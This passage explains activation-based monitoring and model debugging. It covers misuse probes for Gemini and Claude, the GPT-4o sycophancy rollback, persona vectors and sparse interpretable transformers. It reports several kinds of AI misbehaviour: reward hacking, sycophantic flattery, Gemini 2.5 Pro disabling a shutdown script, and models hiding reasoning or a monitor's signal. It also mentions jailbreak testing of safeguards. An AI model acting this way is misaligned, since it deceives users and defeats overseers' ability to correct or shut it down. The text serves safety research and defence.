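A detector doesn't have to use the cause of the behavior it detects, but it should track the intended concept closely enough to work on new kinds of text. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a test of this. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task intended, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire computed a direction by subtracting average activations on simple, artificial code examples, then searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers designing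 processors to do well in speed tests, and another about an image-processing model that cheated by hiding information. Neither resembles the code examples, so the direction seems to represent cheating in general. Goodfire also reports that its probes caught cases missed by monitors that read the models' written reasoning. These results are good evidence that the detector works, but they don't show that removing the direction would stop the cheating.

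### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because such requests closely resemble those of people defending their own systems. The simplest probe they tested scored every token's activation in one middle layer and averaged the scores over all $n$ tokens:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

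They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that combined a request with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in these long prompts. For example, if 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but creates another. If one harmless ten-token passage in a million scores above the threshold by accident, a prompt with 90,000 such passages has about a 9% chance of setting off a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for a compromise. Their selected probe uses a small network to give each token a score $v_j$ and a weight $\alpha_j$, takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens, and keeps the highest average:

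$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad f = \max_t \bar v_t$$

A single odd token now has less influence, but a short harmful passage still counts in full. The actual probe has ten sets of scores and weights. The table compares it with simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests. The overall error is a weighted average over several kinds of prompt, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

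| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 6.18% |
| Weighted average of all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 8.63% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.04% |

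The selected probe's overall error is close to Flash's, and the uncertainties are wide. It did worst on attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, missing 42% of them, and it missed 26% of attacks that develop over several turns. Flash missed about half as many of each. Training a probe directly on long prompts gave an overall error of 2.38% but was 22 times as expensive. An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs found one that did about as well as the selected probe, also without training on long prompts.

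Running the selected probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as using a language model. However, when attacks are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than detected attacks. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If 100 of a million prompts are attacks and the probe detects 91 of them, it also raises about 7,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined it with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes on prompts whose scores fall between two thresholds. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of sending Flash everything. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini products.

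### Anthropic's probes for Claude

Anthropic published a similar two-stage system in the same month, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The system is meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepMind's probes classify only the user's input, while Anthropic's system also monitors Claude's answer during generation and can interrupt it.

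Scoring an unfinished answer complicates training, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences, and only one may go on to become dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then give the error at token $t$ the weight

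$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s}}$$

If an exchange had only two scored positions, with averages of −3 and 3, their weights would be 0.002 and 0.998. The probe is then barely penalised for rating the opening as harmless, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is heavily penalised.

Cunningham and colleagues also had the probe read activations from every layer instead of just one. On a set of recorded jailbreaks, about 1.4% got past the all-layer probe, and more did when it read fewer layers. Information spread across layers makes a repair harder, but here it improved detection. Reading every layer still takes little compute. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, they estimate that the probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small language model with 4 billion parameters.

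In the version built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, exchanges with high probe scores go to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines both scores. Combining them helped because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The system used about an eighth of the computing power of an earlier version whose first stage was a small language model. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, testers found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight target questions.

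The two companies tested different dangers on different data, so these results don't show that Anthropic's monitor is better than DeepMind's. DeepMind's 0.7% is also for a probe alone, while Anthropic's 0.05% was measured after the second stage.

Later work on cyberattacks suggests that probes can sometimes detect misuse better than a language model can. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI trained a probe that was a small recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier tokens. They labelled individual requests and actions instead of whole conversations, so the probe could learn where the harm began. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model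 Kimi K3. The probe was trained on more than a million passages labelled by the same procedure as the test data, which probably helped. Running it on an extra processor slowed the model's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

### SAE features and plain probes

All of these probes use raw activations or representations learned specifically for the task. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAE-based probes did worse than plain ones at detecting harmful intent, although an SAE could let an engineer check which features a detector relies on. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that by December the team had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving practical problems directly.

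A plausible reason is that a plain probe can use everything in the activations, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. An SAE is also trained without reference to what the monitor has to detect, so the signal may be split among many features.

Other comparisons were more favourable to SAEs, particularly when the detector had to combine many tokens. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) mentions an earlier Anthropic test on artificial data about biological weapons in which SAE probes sometimes did better in this situation. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) also found an advantage for SAEs when the detector used each feature's highest activation in the text. This may work because most features are inactive on most tokens, so averaging would dilute the signal from a brief mention,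 while taking the maximum preserves it. How the detector combines tokens can therefore matter as much as whether it uses features or raw activations.

Tillman and Mossing also improved plain probes without using an SAE. They gave the model a prompt describing what to look for, then applied the probe to the resulting activations. This helped most when they had few labelled examples or when the test texts differed from the training texts. But it requires extra computation by the model, which reduces the probe's efficiency advantage.

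SAE features may have an advantage when training data is scarce or unrepresentative. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compared SAE features with plain probes for detecting whether a question can be answered. A plain probe's accuracy on other datasets varied greatly depending on which of ten samples of the same data it was trained on. An SAE's features don't change with that sample, and some worked well on the other datasets. Individual neurons also need no labelled examples, though Shone and Dunlap found them usually weaker than trained classifiers. For a company with plenty of labelled data, a plain probe is still the sensible first choice.

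### What happens when the model changes

A probe's weights apply to one model's coordinates. The rotation of the residual stream described earlier leaves a model's behaviour unchanged but would make an existing probe useless. Separately trained models can differ at least as much, so a developer who replaces a model should expect to train a new probe. Cunningham and colleagues analysed probes on Claude Sonnet 4, but the production version uses activations from Sonnet 4.5. Alfano and colleagues built their probe for one model and left open whether it would transfer to others.

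Further training of the same model usually changes less. OpenAI's SAE, trained on GPT-4o's base model, could still separate misaligned fine-tuned copies from aligned ones. But even if the monitor's direction still works, its threshold may no longer be right. Suppose harmless requests have an average raw score of −3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor flags scores above 0. If the scores are normally distributed, it flags about 0.13% of harmless requests. If an update raises every score by 1, the monitor flags 2.3%, about 17 times as many, although the model's answers may look the same. A drop in scores would be harder to notice, because the monitor would miss more attacks without raising more false alarms.

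The labelled texts are easier to reuse than the probe. Alfano and colleagues trained partly on conversations from other models, by running the text through their own model and saving its activations. After an update, a developer can do the same with old examples, compare the scores, and adjust the threshold or retrain the probe. The developer should also add new examples, since the updated model may misbehave in ways the old ones don't show.

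A classifier that reads text doesn't depend on the monitored model's coordinates, so it usually keeps working after such updates. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes another option, which is to have the model judge its own conversations. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. The model has already processed the conversation, so this takes little extra computation. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues expect these assessments to improve as the models do, whereas a probe's weights stay fixed until someone retrains it. But retraining the model could also change how strictly it judges itself, so this method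 needs testing after updates too.

### Monitors that describe activations in words

A probe detects only what its training examples represent. Tools that turn activations into text, such as the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, can describe things nobody thought to label. Lindsey says reading activations has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads only text will miss more as models write down less of what they compute.

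In the same December 2026 update, Lindsey reports that some of Anthropic's production monitors are being built on tools of this kind, but that the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

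## A debugging procedure for models with no single faulty part

A monitor can flag or block an answer, but someone still has to decide what to change. The cases so far suggest a procedure that starts with tests of behaviour that take little effort, and examines the model's internals only if the cause is still unclear. The table shows which of the seven steps AI companies have documented. The order of the steps, and the idea of following all of them for one fault, are inferences from the evidence.

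| Step | Documented by AI companies | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the fault and measure its rate | OpenAI, Anthropic | |
| 2. Vary the prompt and context | Google DeepMind, Anthropic | |
| 3. Rank candidate directions or neurons | OpenAI, Anthropic | |
| 4. Intervene on sets of candidates at several strengths, with random controls | Several strengths (OpenAI), random controls (Anthropic) | Testing whole sets, which some academic studies have done |
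| 5. Measure off-target effects on a fixed test suite | Anthropic, in its test of 29 features | Using the suite to accept or reject a repair |
| 6. Choose a remedy | OpenAI's prompt change and rollback | Most of the comparison with other remedies |
| 7. Retest after every retraining | Tests of behaviour before each launch | Retesting directions, thresholds and earlier repairs |

### The GPT-4o rollback

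In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before launch. It ran automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, which the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, mainly for harm that a malicious user could cause. A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on measures such as thumbs-up ratings. The automated evaluation results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for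 sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had combined badly. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, had attributed the problem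 to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Separate tests can miss such a fault. Suppose an honest answer normally earns 0.5 more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering answer an extra 0.2. The honest answer still earns more with any one or two of the changes, but with all three, the flattering answer earns 0.1 more. An engineer who tests each change separately will find nothing wrong. One who removes any single change from the finished update will see the fault disappear, but would be wrong to blame only that change.

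Neither statement mentions looking at the model's activations. OpenAI could stop the harm without finding the responsible features because it still had a version without the fault. The rest of the procedure matters more when no such version exists, or when the company wants to keep an update's improvements.

### Reproducing the fault and changing the prompt

To reproduce sycophancy, an engineer could write conversations in which users state false beliefs, propose risky plans or ask for praise of weak work. Running them many times on the old and new versions of the model would show how often each gives sycophantic answers. If a fault appears in one answer in a thousand, 100 reruns will miss it about 90% of the time. The engineer needs about 435 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a repair has halved a 10% fault rate.

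The next step is to change one part of the context at a time. OpenAI found that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so broadly. An engineer could run every test conversation with and without memory on both versions to separate the effect of memory from that of the update.

Sometimes the investigation can stop here. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems in a simulated computer. It was told that the computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when the prompt said "please let us shut you down". The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute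 precedence, Gemini always complied.

This result is good evidence that the conflicting instructions mattered, and it gave the researchers a remedy that didn't require access to the model's internals. It doesn't completely rule out a tendency to avoid shutdown, because a strong enough instruction could also override a weak tendency. An engineer could check by giving the model a similar conflict that doesn't involve shutdown. If the model ignores the less clearly stated instruction as often as it did the shutdown instruction, confusion is the more likely explanation.

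### Choosing and testing candidates

If several explanations still fit the behaviour, the engineer can look inside the model. Nanda and colleagues concluded from their own work that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that researchers with a clear target do better to build a dataset for it. To study sycophancy, the engineer could pair honest and flattering answers to the same prompts, then rank features or neurons by how much their attribution differs between the two.

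Descriptions of activations in words can suggest where to start when nobody understands a fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoders on a benchmark in which AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool outperformed the baselines, and they could succeed without access to the training data that had caused the misalignment. SAEs are harder to use on long transcripts because the list of active features changes at every token. Anthropic has been experimenting with SAEs that work on averages over a whole turn of conversation.

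A ranked list of candidates will contain false ones. Suppose an engineer steers with 1,000 features, ten of which affect the fault, and uses a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. About 50 irrelevant features will pass by chance, five times as many as the real ones. Repeating the test on new prompts would leave only two or three of the 50.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this problem to an error in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it had not corrected for the number of regions tested. Attribution, probes, SAEs and even causal tests can likewise produce plausible explanations of language models whose weights are still random. Méloux and colleagues therefore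 want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives.

A debugging team can apply this advice by repeating its whole search on a fault that doesn't exist. The team randomly splits a set of honest answers into two groups, labels one group "bad", and looks for the features that best separate them. If the best feature from this search changes the model's answers nearly as much as the best one from the real search, the real result is weak. As a second control, the team can steer random features at the same strength as the candidates.

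Engineers also need to test candidates together, because self-repair and parallel paths can hide the role of any one of them. They can't try every combination, since 20 candidates form more than a million possible sets. Instead, they can suppress the top one, two, five, ten and 20 in turn, and compare each result with that of suppressing a random set of the same size. If the fault fades gradually as more candidates are suppressed, many parts probably contribute to it. If it hardly changes, engineers can search again while the first set is suppressed, which may reveal backups. They also need to test each set at several suppression strengths and check that the model's answers remain coherent.

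The engineer should choose which side effects to measure before seeing which intervention works best. For sycophancy, the most important is probably overcorrection. Suppose users state a belief in each of 1,000 conversations, and 200 of the beliefs are false. The original model endorses 30% of the false beliefs and wrongly disputes 2% of the true ones, which makes 60 + 16 = 76 errors. After a repair, it endorses only 10% of the false beliefs but disputes 12% of the true ones. It now makes 20 + 96 = 116 errors, although its sycophancy score has improved by two thirds.

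A fixed test suite lets you compare interventions, but it can't detect a problem it doesn't test for. OpenAI's evaluations missed sycophancy for this reason, while a few of its testers noticed something by talking to the model. Testing a repair therefore requires open-ended conversations as well as scores, and any new fault found in those conversations should be added to the suite.

### Comparing the remedies

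The remedies differ in how soon they help and how much else they change. The speeds listed for the rollback and the prompt change come from the GPT-4o case. Most other entries are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Remedy | Speed | Precision | Reversibility | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | Low, since it also removes the update's improvements | Easy if both versions are kept | Little, but the company still has to repair the update |
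| Prompt change | Hours | Moderate, though it may affect unrelated answers | Immediate | Recheck with each new model |
| Data repair and retraining | Days to months | Good if the cause is known, otherwise uncertain | Requires the earlier weights | Retest after later training |
| Run-time steering | Fast once a direction is known | Varies greatly, with frequent side effects | Immediate | Find the direction and strength again for each model |
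| Weight edit | Fast for one fact | Good for a narrow fact, poor for a broad tendency | Requires the earlier weights | Retest earlier edits, and reapply them to a replacement model |
| External filter | Fast if a suitable classifier exists | Depends on false alarms, and doesn't improve the model's answers | Immediate | Continual testing and updates |

A company can combine these remedies, as OpenAI did when it changed the prompt on Sunday and began the rollback on Monday. The new prompt reduced the harm while engineers restored the old model. Neither action fixed the training that had caused the fault, so a later update could have brought it back. OpenAI therefore planned to refine its training methods and system prompts, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

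A rollback can help only if the previous version didn't have the fault. For a rare but dangerous fault, such as giving instructions for making a weapon, a filter may be the best immediate remedy, because a few false refusals do less harm than one dangerous answer. If the company releases the weights, it has to rely on training or weight edits, because other people can run the model without its prompts, filters or steering.

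Filters also need more upkeep than their low running cost suggests, because a company that stops testing a filter will not know when users have found a way around it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes continual attempts to break the company's safeguards, including a programme with hundreds of participants that offers rewards for finding serious jailbreaks. In October 2026, the company announced that it had met its goal of building an automated method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as those participants combined. It had compared the two on its biological weapons classifiers.

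For many faults, the best lasting remedy is better training data. Nanda and colleagues say that fine-tuning or improving the data is often sufficient. They consider it a good exception to use steering to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, because researchers struggle to write tests so realistic that a capable model can't recognise them as tests.

### Persona vectors and repair through training

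An engineer can also use a direction to improve training instead of steering the finished model. In August 2025, Anthropic introduced persona vectors for this purpose, among others. A persona vector represents a character trait such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It collects activations with and without the trait and subtracts one average from the other:

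$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}$$

The readout along $v$ can then serve as a monitor, and subtracting a multiple of $v$ while the model runs can suppress the trait. But subtracting it leaves the weights unchanged, so the company would have to keep steering, which can have side effects.

Screening training data avoids that problem. Before fine-tuning, the engineer runs the model on each training example and measures the readout along $v$. Examples with high readouts are candidates for removal or rewriting. This could catch flattering answers without obvious keywords. It could also flag appropriate praise, such as a wedding speech, and removing too many examples like that would make the model's answers cold, so someone should read a sample of the flagged examples before deleting any.

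If the company can't clean the data, it can steer during training. Steering toward flattery works best, though it may seem backwards. Suppose the model's normal readout is 1, but the training answers are flattering enough that it fits them best with a readout of 4. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until the readout reached 4. If the engineer adds 3 during training, the total is already 4, so training doesn't push the weights in that direction. When the engineer removes the addition after training, the readout returns to 1. Subtracting 3 during training would have the opposite effect, because the weights would have to produce a readout of 7 for the total to reach 4.

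This arithmetic agrees with an earlier OpenAI result, in which adding the toxic persona direction made GPT-4o better at predicting wrong advice. In real training, however, the data may teach the trait along several directions, and if only one is supplied, the weights could still learn the others. In the BLOCK-EM experiment, misalignment came back along directions that the penalty didn't cover, so the finished model still needs testing without any steering.

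A related method, which Nanda and colleagues call CAFT, removes unwanted concepts from the activations during fine-tuning. Its developers, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, wanted to train a model on data in which every example contains a misleading cue, without changing the data or letting the model learn to use the cue. Their first ideas failed, including one that removed the unwanted directions from the gradients. Removing them from the activations worked, and it could also prevent emergent misalignment. The method is useful when every example contains the cue, because filtering would leave nothing to train on.

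With persona vectors or CAFT, the direction only has to be accurate enough to influence training, and the finished model runs without an intervention. However, a mistake in the direction can have lasting effects on the model, whereas developers can switch off a flawed run-time intervention. For example, if the sycophancy vector also represents politeness, screening training data with it may remove polite examples, which would make the trained model ruder in every conversation.

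### Retesting after each training run

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also said that behavioural problems, including problems with deception, hallucination and personality, could block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good. It planned an optional early test phase for interested users and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. OpenAI had expected the April update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance, so it promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations.

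These changes cover the model's behaviour, but a team that has also used internal tools needs to retest those after each retraining, because its directions, steering strengths and probe thresholds may no longer suit the new weights. The team should rerun the prompts that first triggered the fault and new variations of them, since the model may have learned to answer only the familiar ones correctly. It should also test the model once without the old steering or filter. If the fault has gone, the team can remove the intervention and avoid its side effects.

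### Why laboratories have changed their aims

This procedure requires only a partial understanding of the model, which is also what some leading interpretability teams now aim for. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it was turning to "pragmatic interpretability". It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active features. In hindsight, Nanda and colleagues could not say what a lower reconstruction error allowed anyone to do. They learned more from practical tests, such as comparing SAE-based probes with plain ones.

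The team now recommends choosing a proxy task, a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for a larger goal. They suggest trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's reasoning, steering and probes, and developing something more complicated only when these fail. Nanda and colleagues warn that a proxy task can mislead too. A lie detector that only recognises when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every serious deception.

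Anthropic's team has likewise moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that the team now gives more attention to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misalignment that isn't stated in a model's output. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, partly to predict how a training method will affect a model's alignment.

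### The case for taking networks apart

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, defended the older aim in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025. He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging software by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the partial picture can mislead. A debugger shows the program's whole state and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that an engineer who doesn't know why a repair works can't tell when it will stop working, like someone who changes a program's settings until the error disappears.

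Several cases in earlier sections support this argument. Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation of the cyberattacks, and its auditors could not fully separate a model's awareness of being tested from its caution. A complete account of the computation might have settled both questions, but nobody has one for a production model. Gao admits that the strictest measures of understanding give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques".

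Gao's main evidence that progress is possible comes from networks designed to be easier to analyze. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, and they gradually kept fewer. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many coordinates.

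The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each one while every part of the model outside the circuit was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the network had no adequate backup.

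One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single marks. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The circuit has nine connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, few enough for a person to check them all.

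Another circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. In a simplified version, a nested list has two opening brackets and a flat list has one. After ten tokens, the averages are 0.2 and 0.1, and a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, and the model wrongly treats it as flat. The researchers correctly predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this error. Long lists also caused the error in dense models of similar ability.

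Even here, the model has no single wrong number to correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.08 would fix the nested list of 20 tokens but make the model treat the flat list of ten tokens as nested. The model fails because it uses an average to count, so a proper repair would have to change that method. But the engineer would know this, and which inputs to test, before trying an edit.

The main obstacle is computing power. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. They have not managed to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and on harder tasks some concepts were still spread over several parts. They studied three circuits by hand, and each took about a day of work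 to understand.

They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one, training the two to match through "bridges", learned functions that translate activations between them at every layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon. The researchers call these results preliminary, but suggest training a sparse model to match a large one only on an important topic such as deception or refusal, which would take far fewer resources than explaining everything the large model does.

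A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these networks could each be explained on their own, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70M. Such explanations would let an engineer inspect the connections between parts as well as the parts themselves.

Cammarata thinks engineers may not need specially trained networks, because the neurons of ordinary ones are already mostly readable. He says he and colleagues have found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. He also re-examined a circuit he and Chris Olah found in an image model in 2019. A car detector in it seemed to spread its signal across unrelated dog neurons, and the circuit became a standard example of superposition. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. If he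 is right, AI agents could study a production model's own neurons and circuits on a large scale. *On optimism for interpretability*, from his employer Goodfire, similarly argues that companies can engineer understandable frontier models, though Goodfire has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

One reader of Gao's essay objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question confidently requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. Self-repair makes ruling it out difficult in practice. Another reader replied that pragmatic methods also have a limit. If a company trains a model until a monitor stops raising alarms, the model may learn to hide the signal while keeping the fault. A deeper understanding could help engineers correct the cause, and might be harder for a model to evade.

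Nanda and colleagues regard this work as one bet among several and don't ask others to stop it. They want to judge it by whether it solves practical problems. Weight-sparse models have passed a small test of that kind by predicting errors that also occur in dense models. A harder test would be to use a bridge to find the cause of a fault such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, and show that the repair has fewer side effects than changing the prompt or improving the training data.
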